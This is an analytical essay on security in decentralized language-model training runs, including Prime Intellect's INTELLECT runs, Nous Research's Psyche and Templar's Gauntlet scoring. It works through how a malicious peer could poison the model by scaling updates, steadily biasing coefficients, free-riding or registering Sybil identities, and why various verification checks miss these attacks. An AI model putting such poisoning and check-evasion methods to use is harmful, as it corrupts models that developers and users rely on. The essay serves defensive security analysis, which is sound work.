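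Suppose an honest tensor has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.001, so that the range runs from −0.006 to 0.006. A saboteur multiplies every number by 1,000. The standard deviation is now 1 and the range runs from −6 to 6, so each number lands in the same bucket as before. The labels are identical. Only the table has changed, and every value in it is 1,000 times larger. In general, if *Q*(*x*) is the quantized version of a tensor *x*, then

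*Q*(*c* · *x*) = *c* · *Q*(*x*)

for any positive number *c*. The receiver reconstructs the oversized update faithfully, and the clipping removes nothing that it would not also have removed from the honest one. An update that points in the wrong direction gets through just as easily. A saboteur who had already modified the software could also skip the calculation and write any values into the table.

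Clipping does limit one kind of accident, in which a flipped bit in memory corrupts a single number. Take a tensor with a million numbers, again with a standard deviation of 0.001, and let one of them become 1,000. That raises the standard deviation of the whole tensor to about 1, so clipping reduces the corrupted number from 1,000 to about 6. But 6 is still thousands of times larger than the other values. The buckets are now about 0.047 wide, so practically all the other numbers fall into the middle two, and most of the information in the tensor is lost.

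Jaghouar and colleagues present the quantization as a way to save bandwidth, so none of this is a flaw in it. It had no visible effect on the loss because the peers did the additions in full precision. But it isn't evidence that the run had any protection against a Byzantine peer.

The remaining check was the loss curve, which the operators and anyone with a web browser could follow. An attack that badly damaged the model would have shown up there, and the operators could have gone back to a checkpoint, as they did after losing the four peers. They would then have had to find the culprit without access to the separate updates. The finished model's test scores are some evidence against crude damage, though they would not have revealed a backdoor. The model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while LLaMA-7B, which Meta had trained on the same number of tokens in a conventional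 data center, scored 35.1%. LLaMA-7B did better on some other tests, so the two were roughly comparable.

### INTELLECT-2 and later models

Prime Intellect let untrusted machines join its next run, but its own trusted cluster computed all the gradients. The run, described in *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), improved an existing 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Outside contributors generated the attempts, called rollouts, for problems in mathematics and programming. Each contributor's machine attached a 258-byte fingerprint to every 32 tokens of text to show that it had used the current model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) built the fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding differences between GPUs hardly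 affect large values. A trusted validator ran the text through its own copy of the model and compared the values, allowing small differences. In the *TOPLOC* tests, at most 28 of the 128 values differed significantly when honest machines used different GPUs or software, while a changed prompt altered at least 67; the limit was 38. Making the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, and checking a submission typically took less than a minute. If a submission failed, the system rejected it, penalized the contributor and removed the machine from the run.

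Generated text is easier to verify than a pseudo-gradient. A model has to write one token at a time, since each depends on the ones before it, but a validator already has the whole text and can process all the tokens in a single pass, up to 100 times faster. To check a pseudo-gradient, a validator has to repeat the training steps in order, because each step starts where the last one ended. A false rollout that goes undetected also does less direct harm than a false pseudo-gradient, because the trusted cluster still decides how to change the model. TOPLOC alone misses a contributor who writes the text with a model that needs less compute and uses the full model only for the fingerprints, so INTELLECT-2 also checked whether the chosen tokens were plausible for the full model. Prime Intellect then moved away from outside contributors for its main models. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues,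 2025) describes how the company took GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.ai, and trained it further for two months on a cluster of 512 GPUs with fast data-center connections. The next version is the same model after more reinforcement learning, according to Prime Intellect's model card, *INTELLECT-3.1*.

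## Psyche: a blockchain coordinator, witnesses and an unfinished check on gradients

Prime Intellect moved its main models into a data center, but Nous Research, the developer of the Hermes series of open language models, kept training over the internet. In May 2025 it launched Psyche, a system meant to eventually let strangers train a model together. A program on a public blockchain tracks who is in the run and what stage the run has reached, which was part of the job of Prime Intellect's platform for INTELLECT-1. *Democratizing AI*, the Nous Research post that introduced Psyche, proposes catching cheaters by having peers repeat each other's work. The company had no practical version of that check when it began its first large Psyche run, Consilience 40B, and it screened the participants.

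### One training step

Psyche uses Solana, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers maintain together so that no single computer can quietly rewrite it. The coordinator is a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain that carries out fixed rules. It holds the list of participants and the current phase of the run. The model and the updates are far too large to store there, so peers send them directly to one another.

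Psyche splits a run into epochs of, for example, 500 training steps, and peers join or leave between epochs. At the start of an epoch, the coordinator waits until enough peers have connected, then gives them time to download and load the model.

1. The coordinator supplies a random seed, which determines the text each peer will train on and which peers will also serve as witnesses.
2. Each peer fetches its text, computes a gradient and compresses its update into a small file called a DisTrO result.
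3. It announces the file to the others with a hash that identifies it, and they download it.
4. The witnesses, who train like everyone else, each send the coordinator a compact record of the results they have received.
5. Once enough witnesses have reported (a quorum), the coordinator starts the next step. If there is no quorum, if too few peers remain or if the epoch is over, some of the peers save a checkpoint and the run goes back to waiting for members.
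6. Each peer combines the results and updates its own copy of the model.

These stages overlap so that GPUs don't sit idle during downloads. While peers train on step 1, they share their results from step 0, and the witnesses report on those results. Everyone applies them in step 2. A check therefore has about one step to stop a bad result before it enters the model. A slower check could still identify the sender, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, but the model would have to recover from the damage.

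A peer that doesn't receive another's result reports this to the coordinator in a message called a health check. After enough reports, the coordinator removes the silent peer, and the others train on its share of the text. This is a slightly better test than INTELLECT-1's heartbeat because a peer has to deliver a file. But a large enough group could expel an honest peer by sending false reports. The protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues discourages this by removing the accuser too. Nous Research describes no penalty for a false report.

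Peers identify themselves with cryptographic keys and encrypt their connections, which gives them most of the protection INTELLECT-1 got from its private network. But each peer can generate as many keys as it likes, so the keys don't prevent a Sybil attack, in which one person fills many places on the coordinator's list.

Newcomers can get the model by downloading a checkpoint that a few designated peers uploaded to Hugging Face after the last epoch, or by collecting its layers from several peers at once. Either way, the parameters come from other participants, with the same risk of a faulty copy as in INTELLECT-1. The post mentions no independent check that they are correct.

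### DisTrO and its one-bit mode

DiLoCo saves bandwidth by having peers communicate rarely. Psyche's peers communicate after every step, so each update has to be very small. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that DisTrO, Nous Research's family of optimizers, grew out of. Templar also used this method in its first run.

In DeMo, each peer keeps its own momentum, a running total of its gradients in which older ones count for less and less. The peer cuts this into blocks, typically of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, with a coefficient giving each pattern's strength. The peer sends only the largest few coefficients and their positions. It then subtracts some or all of what it sent from its momentum, so the parts it left out can build up and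 be sent in a later step. The receivers combine everyone's coefficients, reverse the transform and use the result to update the model.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model with about 300 million parameters. Each GPU sent 8 of the 4,096 coefficients in a block, or 512 times fewer numbers than in ordinary training. Each number and its position took about 12 bytes, versus 2 bytes per parameter in ordinary training, so traffic fell by a factor of 85, from 637 megabytes per step to 7.5. The model did at least as well as the ordinarily trained one on three standard tests. Nous Research later found that the sign of each coefficient was enough, so Psyche has an optional one-bit mode in which a peer sends only a plus or a minus for each position it has chosen. This makes the files less than a third of the size.

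The one-bit mode also limits sabotage, although Nous Research presents it only as a way to save bandwidth. INTELLECT-1's compression preserved the size of an update, however extreme. With one-bit compression,

*Q*(*c* · *x*) = *Q*(*x*)

for any positive number *c*. An enlarged update produces exactly the same file as the original, and as long as receivers accept nothing but plus and minus, a peer has one vote on each coefficient it sends. If 13 honest peers send a plus and a saboteur sends a minus, the total is still +12. The protection is weaker than this suggests because peers choose their own positions. When a saboteur picks a coefficient that nobody else has sent, its vote is the only one.

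With the one-bit mode off, a single huge result can outweigh all the others. The basic algorithm in *DeMo* still limits the damage from one step, because it keeps only the sign of the combined momentum for each parameter and moves every parameter by the same small amount. A saboteur could therefore choose the direction of the step without making it any longer. *DeMo* also allows other update rules without this limit, and Nous Research doesn't say which rule or compression mode Consilience used.

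DisTrO also makes individual results easier to check, because peers exchange them through an all-gather. Anyone in the run could inspect a single peer's result, compare it with others or leave it out, which INTELLECT-1's all-reduce did not allow.

### What a witness can attest

Psyche's witnesses have to tell the coordinator which results arrived. Their reports have to be short because one aim of the test network was to reduce the number and size of blockchain transactions, so they send a Bloom filter instead of a plain list of hashes. If a run used 256-bit hashes, a list of 100 results would take 25,600 bits, while a Bloom filter can represent the same set in about 1,000 bits.

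A Bloom filter starts as a row of *m* bits, all set to 0. To add an item, the witness runs it through *h* different hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, anyone can compute the same positions. If one of those bits is 0, the item is definitely not in the set. If they are all 1, it probably is, but other items may have set all of those bits between them. After *n* items, the probability of such a false positive is about

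*p* ≈ (1 − e^(−*hn*/*m*))^*h*.

With 100 items, 1,000 bits and 7 hash functions, the exponent is −0.7 and about half the bits are 1. The chance that seven positions all hold a 1 is 0.503⁷, so a missing result has about a 0.8% chance of looking as if it had arrived. Nous Research accepted such errors to keep the record small.

Adding witnesses doesn't necessarily make false positives rarer, because two witnesses that received the same results and use the same hash functions will produce identical filters, with the same false positives. A dishonest witness can also attest to every possible result by setting every bit to 1, unless the coordinator rejects filters that are too full. Neither weakness matters much if the only problem is that results occasionally go missing.

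The larger limitation is that even with a perfect filter, a witness proof shows only that a result was received. Suppose a peer skips the training and fills its file with random positions and signs. The file arrives on time in the correct format, its hash matches, and every witness truthfully adds it to the filter. The coordinator gets its quorum, and the other peers apply the random numbers to the model.

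Some descriptions of Psyche blur this distinction. A Nous Research post lists checking the "liveness and correctness" of other peers among a witness's tasks, but also explains that the filters check that peers have shared their results. Galaxy Research, which covers the cryptocurrency industry, wrote in a 2025 report on decentralized training that the hash accompanying each result proves the peer did the work correctly. A hash can show that the file didn't change after the peer committed to it, which is useful if someone later repeats the work, but it doesn't show that the work was correct, because even a file of random numbers has a hash.

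### Repeating another peer's work

Nous Research proposed checking whether a peer trained properly by having another peer repeat the same work and compare the results. LambdaClass, a software company that helped develop Psyche, wrote in its post *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research* that selected nodes "should" do this and that the developers were still exploring how to compare results.

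The simplest check would require the two results to be identical, but it would reject honest peers, as the hash checks of Gorbunov and colleagues can when hardware differs. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the 1 is lost to rounding, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. GPUs may add the same numbers in different orders, and training involves billions of such operations.

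DisTrO adds further differences. Nous Research notes that peers never average their full, uncompressed updates, so their copies of the model drift very slightly apart. Selecting the largest coefficients can then magnify a tiny difference. If two coefficients are almost equal and there is room for only one, a rounding error may determine which one a peer sends.

Local momentum also makes checking difficult, though the company's discussion of verification doesn't mention it. A DisTrO result depends on the peer's earlier batches as well as the current one. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, momentum faded by only 0.1% per step, so a gradient from 700 steps earlier still had half its original weight, apart from whatever the peer had already sent. To reproduce a result, a checker therefore needs the peer's momentum from just before the step as well as the current batch. For a 40-billion-parameter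 model, that momentum takes up about 80 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a dishonest peer could tamper with it before handing it over. Two peers could instead start from the same momentum and train on the same text for a whole epoch, but then one of them would contribute nothing new.

Since exact matching fails, Nous Research proposed measuring how similar two results are and named three ways to do it. It also proposed using experiments to learn how much honest peers' results normally differ.

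- The Jaccard index compares the sets of positions that the two peers chose. It is the number of positions they share divided by the number that appear in either set, so it runs from 0 to 1.
- The Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding values.
- The Hamming distance counts the places where the two results differ, however large or small each difference is.

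Suppose a checker repeats a step in one-bit mode and gets four coefficients from a block: a plus at positions 3, 17 and 101, and a minus at position 40. All other positions count as 0. The table compares several possible submissions with this result. In the last row, one-bit mode is off, and the submission contains a value 1,000 times too large.

| Submitted result | Jaccard index | Manhattan distance | Hamming distance |
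|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same positions, all signs reversed | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Honest, but with position 205 instead of 101 after a near-tie | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Dishonest, with position 999 deliberately chosen instead of 101 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Same positions, with one value of 1,000 instead of 1 | 1 | 999 | 1 |

The Jaccard index misses the reversed signs because it compares only positions. The Hamming distance counts the enormous value as a single difference. It also works poorly on full-precision numbers, where rounding alone can make almost every value differ slightly. Nous Research warns that an attacker could make differences cancel out in the Manhattan distance. Strictly speaking, absolute differences can't cancel, but their total doesn't show their positions or signs. An attacker could replace the scattered errors of an honest result with deliberate changes that add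 up to the same amount.

Nous Research argues that the three measures compensate for each other's weaknesses, and in the second and last rows at least one measure does expose the fraud. But the honest near-tie and the deliberate substitution have the same score on all three, so a checker who accepts the first has to accept the second. The attacker can then choose position 999 at every step, and the deviations add up, while honest near-ties fall in different places and mostly cancel. A similarity test applied to each step separately is as vulnerable to this steady bias as the memoryless aggregation rules that Karimireddy and colleagues studied. Catching it would require comparing a peer's deviations over many steps.

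A strict threshold leads to accusations against honest peers with unusual hardware or slightly different copies of the model, while a loose one lets attackers steer the model slowly. Nous Research recognizes both dangers and says that only experiments can show how far an attacker could push a model while staying within the threshold. In the same post, it calls practical verification "still an open problem".

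### How often a cheat would be caught

Even a decisive check would cost too much to run on every result, because it would double the computation. Checking at random is much cheaper. If the system rechecks a fraction *r* of a peer's steps and the peer cheats in a fraction *c* of them, the chance of at least one catch in *T* steps is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *rc*)^*T*.

If 1% of steps are rechecked and a peer cheats in 10% of its steps, each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the peer. The probability of catching it at least once is 39% over a single epoch of 500 steps, about 63% over 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 95% over about 3,000 steps.

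| Share of steps in which the peer cheats | Chance of a catch in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 100% | more than 99.99% |

So rare checks work well against a free-rider who never trains but poorly against a saboteur who needs only a few steps, because a cheat gets away with an average of 99 false results before the first catch, whether it sends them in a row or spreads them out. Rare checks may deter someone who wants to earn rewards for a long time, provided a ban would mean a substantial loss and the person can't return with a new key.

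These figures assume that a recheck always detects a false result. If it detects only half of them, the 63% falls to 39%. Checks can also wrongly accuse honest peers. If a similarity test wrongly rejects 1 honest result in 1,000, a run with 24 peers and the same 1% checking rate would have about a 21% chance of at least one false accusation every 1,000 steps. A system could require several failures before banning anyone, but that would give real cheats more time.

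The peer must also be unable to predict which steps someone will check. Psyche's coordinator issues its random seed at the start of a step because peers need it to find their text. If the same seed also selected the steps to recheck, a peer could see which steps those were and cheat only on the others. The selection has to come after the peer commits to its result, as in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues.

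### Whether the check now exists

Later publications do not report a solution. The introduction to Psyche's documentation says that consensus mechanisms, game theory and careful protocol design "will ensure" a coherent model without requiring participants to trust each other, but this states an intention and does not describe a test. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, about a model the company later trained on Psyche, credits the Solana blockchain's consensus with securing the network. Consensus protects the membership list and the sequence of phases, but peers exchange gradients outside the blockchain, and the post mentions no recomputation or similarity test.

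Epoch AI lists trust as one of the three main added difficulties of training over the internet, but expects that it won't prevent large-scale training. Epoch makes a similar prediction about unreliable, mismatched hardware and supports it with examples of systems that cope with such hardware. It gives no argument for its prediction about trust, and Psyche is a weak precedent because its largest run avoided the problem by choosing its participants.

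### Consilience 40B

The first public test of DisTrO took place in late 2024, before Psyche launched, and used the same code. Five providers, including Oracle and Lambda Labs, supplied the machines to train a 15-billion-parameter model. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* reports that the run passed 11,000 steps, that new machines joined partway through and that individual failures had no effect. These results concern crashes rather than false updates, which the providers, as established data-center companies, had no obvious reason to send.

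According to the same announcement, Nous Research would at first screen compute providers and whitelist their machines for Psyche's test network, then open the network to everyone over time. The company invited interested people to email it, but the hardware requirements ruled out most of them. In a thread on Nous Research's forum, *Doing a new 5090 build*, someone who was building a computer with a high-end gaming card asked about contributing. The reply was that the test network was taking on groups with 64 H100s for the time being and would accommodate smaller contributions later. INTELLECT-1 had accepted single machines with eight H100s, and its whole network never exceeded 112.

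Consilience began in May 2025. Nous Research planned to train the 40-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens, mostly web text in English and other languages, with some computer code, but the run completed only a small part of that. Lidin and colleagues, who also describe the run as whitelisted, evaluated a checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens, or 6% of the plan. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training to that point took about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, nearly five times as many as INTELLECT-1. The checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing on its four-choice questions. Because the model was at an early stage, such a low score is no evidence that anyone damaged it, but it also means the test scores are little help in judging whether the updates were sound.

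The publicly known problem was instability. According to Galaxy Research, the loss jumped sharply several times. The team returned to the last healthy checkpoint and added Skip-Step, which skips any update whose loss or gradient size is several standard deviations from the average. Galaxy Research doesn't give the cause, the length of the interruption or the amount of training lost. It treats the spikes, which also occur in conventional runs, as an optimization problem. But a bad update could have caused the same jump in the loss, and Psyche had no working correctness test to distinguish between the two causes.

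Skip-Step is the closest thing to a defense against bad updates that anyone has described in the run. How much it protects depends on where peers apply it, which Galaxy Research doesn't specify. If each peer tests only its own gradient, Skip-Step catches accidents on honest machines, but a saboteur can remove the test. If peers test their combined update, it can stop a large outlier, but it also discards all the honest work from that step, so a saboteur who sent an outlier every time could halt training. In either case, it would miss a small malicious change that stayed within the normal range.

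Neither Galaxy Research nor Nous Research's posts report an attack. An attacker had little to gain, because Psyche was not yet using its reward mechanism when Galaxy Research wrote its report. Nous Research had promised cryptographic incentives that would motivate GPU owners and protect the integrity of their work. Under the plan, the coordinator gives peers points for verified work, and a second smart contract exchanges the points for tokens. If the company switched on the rewards before it had a check on correctness, "verified" could mean only that the witnesses had received a file, and a peer that sent random numbers would earn as much as one that did the training.

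Psyche Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the models on Hugging Face, lists three sets of trained weights for Consilience 40B, last updated on May 15, August 1 and August 14, 2025. The list gives no reason for the three sets, but restarts are one possibility. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* said the run had shown that training at this scale was possible over the internet and that the company would now concentrate on making better models. It didn't mention the remaining 94% of the tokens or any security problem. Lidin and colleagues still called Consilience ongoing in March 2026, but the Foundation's later uploads were much smaller models.

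### The later runs

The company's next project was experiments to find the best mixture of training data. The Foundation's page shows 4-billion-parameter models whose names correspond to different combinations of web pages, documents, code and mathematics. The company chose smaller models to compare datasets, but they are also cheaper to retrain, which would make it easier to repeat a suspicious run.

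Nous Research wrote that Psyche's smart contracts coordinated these runs with "no human intermediary". This is a fair description of each step, since no employee has to assign text, count witness reports or start the next phase. But human decisions also protected Consilience. A smart contract can enforce a membership list, but people at Nous Research had decided which providers could join. When the loss spiked, people also chose a checkpoint to go back to and changed the optimizer.

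The next large model was Hermes 4.3, which has 36 billion parameters. Nous Research made it by further training Seed-OSS-36B, an open model by ByteDance, rather than pretraining a model from scratch. The run used 24 nodes in data centers and processed an average of 144,000 tokens per second. Nous Research reports that the run was stable throughout and that the nodes finished exchanging results while they were still training on the next step, so communication didn't slow them down.

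The company also trained a second version conventionally, and the Psyche version did better on a set of tests. This is stronger evidence against crude corruption than there is for INTELLECT-1, because the comparison model had the same starting point and much the same training recipe. But the two versions used different optimizers, so their parameters would differ even if every peer was honest, and comparing them can't reveal tampering.

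The sources are less clear about who could take part. The documentation directs prospective contributors to instructions for joining an existing run, and Psyche's design allows either open participation or a selected group. But the announcement of Hermes 4.3 doesn't say who operated the 24 nodes or how they were admitted. Neither it nor *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the promised change to a permissionless network had taken place.

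## Templar-1B: scoring every stranger's update by its effect on loss

Templar, a training project on the Bittensor network, let anyone join and relied on testing their updates, whereas Consilience had a list of approved participants and no working test. Bittensor is a blockchain with many subnets, each with its own task, and it pays people who do computing work for them in its own currency, TAO. In Templar's subnet, peers (called miners there) trained a language model, and validators scored their updates, which determined what each peer earned.

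The run produced Templar-1B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as, to their knowledge, the first truly permissionless pretraining of a language model. The claim looks fair compared with earlier runs. Training Transformers Together came closest, but its volunteers needed a Hugging Face account and the organizers could ban them. Templar had no control over who registered or what hardware they used.

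Staying registered was harder than joining. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, an undated guide to the subnet, warns that peers who ran only the default training script would lose their registration. It also says that peers needed H100s and excellent internet connections. The run used about 200 GPUs. The best peers could earn up to 28 TAO a day, which gave them a reason both to improve their training code and to fake the work.

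### Measuring results instead of repeating work

Templar's first design relied on recomputation, the check that Nous Research had proposed for Psyche. According to *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets* (Kassab and Bloomberg, 2024), validators computed gradients themselves, compared them with the peers' output and ranked the peers accordingly. The peers kept their models synchronized by constantly exchanging random slices of them. Kassab and Bloomberg, who were choosing which subnets a Bittensor validator should support, expected Bittensor's hostile setting to produce sturdier systems than the "controlled environments" of Prime Intellect and Nous Research.

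Lidin and colleagues report that in an early version, probably this one, they let the models of peers and validators drift partly apart. This caused serious trouble because, when a validator measured a poor loss, it was hard to tell whether the peer had sent a bad update or their models differed. From then on, every participant had to hold the same model.

Templar's new scoring system, Gauntlet, drops recomputation and measures whether an update lowers the model's loss. It is meant to reward peers who improve on the instructions, for example by training on more text than required, which schemes that verify an exact computation cannot do. It also avoids the rounding problem that held up Psyche's check, because honest GPUs that round differently produce slightly different updates with almost the same effect on the loss.

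One round works as follows.

1. Each peer receives its own assigned pages from FineWebEdu, a public collection of educational web text.
2. It trains on those pages and on as much other text as it can manage, compresses its update with DeMo and uploads the file during a short "put window" at the end of the round.
3. A validator runs quick checks on many peers and measures the effect on the loss for a few randomly chosen ones.
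4. The validator adjusts its scores and periodically posts them to the blockchain, which pays the peers accordingly.
5. All participants download the updates of the 15 top-scoring peers, combine them in the same way and apply the result.

Learn Bittensor reports a round length of 84 seconds. At that pace, the run's 20,000 rounds would take about 19 days.

### The loss test

The central measurement compares the model's loss before and after a trial application of one peer's update:

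LossScore(Δ, *D*) = *L*(θ, *D*) − *L*(θ − βΔ, *D*).

Here Δ is the peer's update (its pseudo-gradient), *D* is a sample of training text, θ is the current model, *L*(θ, *D*) is its loss on the sample, and β is the size of the trial step. An update that lowers the loss from 3.000 to 2.998 scores 0.002. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

Lidin and colleagues made the trial step smaller than the real one by setting its size, β, to a fixed fraction of the learning rate α, which determines how far a normal round moves the model. A single peer's update is noisier than the combination of 15, so taking a full step with it was more likely to raise the loss and made the ranking of peers inconsistent.

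*Zeno* had used the same before-and-after comparison seven years earlier, though Lidin and colleagues don't cite it. The two systems differ mainly in how many updates they test. *Zeno*'s server tests every update in every round, so the set of faulty workers can change each time. Templar's validators tested only five peers per round, so Gauntlet relies on the assumption that the others still behave as they did when last tested.

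*Zeno* also subtracts a penalty for the length of an update, and Gauntlet doesn't. Lidin and colleagues write that badly scaled updates often get poor loss scores anyway. That follows from the formula above, but not from their step-by-step algorithm, which reduces every number in the update to its sign and then takes a step of size α, to match the way peers apply the real update. As in Psyche's one-bit mode, enlarging an update doesn't change its signs, so one that a saboteur has multiplied by 1,000 gets the same score as the original. If the validators ran the algorithm as printed, the loss test could not detect this attack, and peers had to defend against it later, when they combined the updates.

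### From scores to ratings

Raw LossScores were a poor basis for payment because the same peer, doing the same thing, could get very different scores in consecutive rounds. The ranking of peers within a round was more reliable, and peers that had processed more text tended to rank higher. Gauntlet therefore treats each round's test as a match between the chosen peers and keeps a running rating for each, called the LossRating.

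It uses a rating system that Vivek Joshy described in *OpenSkill* (2024). Such systems come from games. *PandaSkill* (2025), a study of professional video game players, explains the idea through Elo, the chess rating, in which a player gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Later systems also track how uncertain each rating is, and some can handle matches among many players. Ratings suit Templar because a validator can use them to compare two peers it has never tested in the same round.

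However, a ranking discards the size of the differences between peers' scores. Lidin and colleagues argue that harmful updates get highly negative scores, which lets the system quickly reduce a malicious peer's weight. But in a match among five peers, a peer whose update would wreck the model gets the same fifth place as an honest peer who was slightly slower than the other four.

The tests were also infrequent. If each of the 200 GPUs was a separate peer and one validator chose five at random each round, it would have tested each peer about once every 40 rounds, or once an hour. A peer that turned hostile would have had a 36% chance (0.975⁴⁰) of going 40 rounds without a loss test. Several validators choosing independently would have tested each peer more often.

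### Assigned pages against copying

Every peer's uploads are public, so a peer can copy a competitor's file and post it as its own before the put window closes. One person can also send the same file under several names. In both cases the update still lowers the loss.

Gauntlet's answer is the assigned pages. A peer may train on anything it likes as long as it includes its own pages, which differ from everyone else's. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so the validator calculates the LossScore twice, once on the peer's assigned pages and once on random text. It then updates a running score μ:

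μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore(Δ, *D*ᵃˢˢⁱᵍⁿᵉᵈ) − LossScore(Δ, *D*ʳᵃⁿᵈᵒᵐ)).

The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past results count. The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned pages and −1 if it helped more on the random ones. If a peer trains on its assigned pages and passes this comparison nine times out of ten, μ settles around 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A copied update was trained on someone else's pages, so it should pass about half the time, which keeps μ near 0. New peers also start with μ at 0.

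The comparison has to be repeated because a copier has a 50% chance of passing any single test. At roughly one test an hour, ten tests take more than nine hours.

An operator with two identities could also pass the test with duplicates, by training on both sets of assigned pages and uploading the combined update under both names. Each identity would then do better on its own pages than on random text. The model loses little, since the operator has done two peers' worth of work, but each identity earns a better rating because it looks like a peer that processed twice as much text. With more identities, each set of pages makes up a smaller part of the training and the difference in scores shrinks, so the trick has some limit, which Lidin and colleagues do not report.

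### Quick checks and the 0.75 penalty

Between loss tests, validators run less compute-intensive checks on a larger group of peers, which always includes the current top 15. A peer fails if it uploads nothing, misses the put window or sends data with the wrong dimensions or number type. It also fails if its copy of the model has fallen too far behind.

To test this, each peer reports two parameter values from every tensor in its model. The validator computes

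SyncScore = (1 / α*N*) · Σᵢ |θᵢ(validator) − θᵢ(peer)|,

where *N* is the number of reported values and θᵢ is the *i*-th of them. Each round moves every parameter up or down by exactly α. A peer that missed one round is therefore off by α everywhere and scores 1. Templar set the limit at 3.

The score is only a rough count of missed rounds because steps in opposite directions cancel, and Lidin and colleagues call it a heuristic. If the directions were as random as coin tosses, a peer could miss about 15 rounds before its average error reached three steps. Peers also report the values used for the score, so someone with an outdated model could try to copy them from an up-to-date peer.

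After each failed check, the validator multiplies the peer's running score, μ, by 0.75. A score of 0.8 drops to about 0.19 after five failures, which takes seven minutes if the validator checks the peer every round. Learn Bittensor mentions peers who did good work at first, then switched off their machines and tried to rely on their reputation, and this penalty removes them quickly. Only the loss test can catch a peer that uploads random numbers on time and in the right format.

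### How scores become payments

The two ratings combine by multiplication:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating.

So a copier with an excellent LossRating still ends up near zero. The validator then converts the scores into shares of the reward. If *s*ₚ is the PeerScore of peer *p* and *s*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest score of all, the share is

*x*ₚ = (*s*ₚ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)² / Σₖ (*s*ₖ − *s*ₘᵢₙ)²,

where the sum runs over all peers. Take three peers with scores of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the lowest score leaves 0, 1 and 2, and squaring gives 0, 1 and 4. The shares are 0, 0.2 and 0.8, although the best peer's score was only one and a half times the second-best.

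Lidin and colleagues chose the exponent of 2 to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones. Someone with ten GPUs should combine them to produce one good update instead of registering ten times. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) calls a payment rule Sybil-proof if nobody can raise their total pay by moving part of their work to a new identity. Gauntlet's rule has this property if splitting the hardware also splits the score. A peer 4 points above the minimum has a weight of 16 before normalization, while two peers each 2 points above it have a combined weight of 8. But two identities that share one combined update, as described above, might each score close to 4 points above the minimum, for a combined weight close to 32.

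Subtracting the minimum score makes everyone's pay depend on the worst peer. With scores of 0 and 3, a copier at 0 gets nothing. If a third peer joins with a score of −1, that peer gets nothing, the copier gets 6% for no work, and the peer at 3 gets 94%. A person could register an identity just to score badly, for example by sending updates that increase the loss on its assigned pages.

Noisy scores may let some useless work earn money under any rule of this type. Zanolini and Le proved that if scores have independent, normally distributed errors, a rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back also pays something, on average, for a change that does nothing. They suggest charging a fee for each submission. Their proof covers contests in which each accepted entry replaces the previous best, so it doesn't apply directly to peers whose updates are averaged. But Gauntlet also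 bases pay on noisy measurements, and its reward shares are never negative.

### Combining 15 updates

The scores determine influence on the model as well as payment. Only the 15 top-scoring peers have any influence, and each counts for one fifteenth. Lidin and colleagues say this favors a small number of well-equipped peers and keeps the rest as spares for when one of the 15 becomes unreliable. They don't give security as a reason, but the rule also means that a saboteur must first reach the top group, which is somewhat like the probation period in the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues.

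Before combining the updates, each participant scales them all to the same length:

*q* ← *q* / ‖*q*‖₂,

where *q* is the list of coefficients in a peer's compressed file and ‖*q*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The participant adds up the scaled lists with equal weights, reverses DeMo's compression and keeps only the sign of each resulting number. Every parameter then moves by α in one direction or the other.

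Lidin and colleagues relate both steps to research on Byzantine fault tolerance, but they introduced only the scaling for that purpose. The sign step came from DeMo, where it helps training converge. It also lets a peer that has fallen behind catch up by loading an old checkpoint and replaying the small files of signs from the rounds it missed.

As with the basic DeMo algorithm, keeping only the signs limits the size of a step, but one participant can still control its direction. If 14 honest updates have length 1 and a saboteur's has length 1,000, their sum points almost exactly in the saboteur's direction, and nearly all its signs match those of the saboteur's update. If all 15 updates have the same length, the saboteur's has no more weight than any other.

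Someone did try this attack. According to Learn Bittensor, a participant discovered on Christmas Day that updates with very large values could disrupt the whole subnet, and the developers stayed awake for 48 hours fixing the problem. The guide doesn't give the year, but it was evidently 2024, since the team registered the subnet that October and published Gauntlet in 2025. The guide describes the fix only as "stronger defenses". Lidin and colleagues don't mention the incident, but they report that equal scaling "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers" and had no effect on convergence in simulations where all peers cooperated. They give no figures for either result.

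Even when all updates have the same length, a saboteur can outweigh the honest peers in a small part of the model by concentrating its whole update there, because honest updates are spread over all the parameters. If every update has length 1, an evenly spread honest update has length √*f* within a fraction *f* of the model, so 14 of them in perfect agreement have a combined length of 14√*f*. The saboteur's update outweighs them when 14√*f* is less than 1, so it can dominate up to 1/196 of the model, or about half a percent. Honest peers never agree perfectly, so the real share would be larger.

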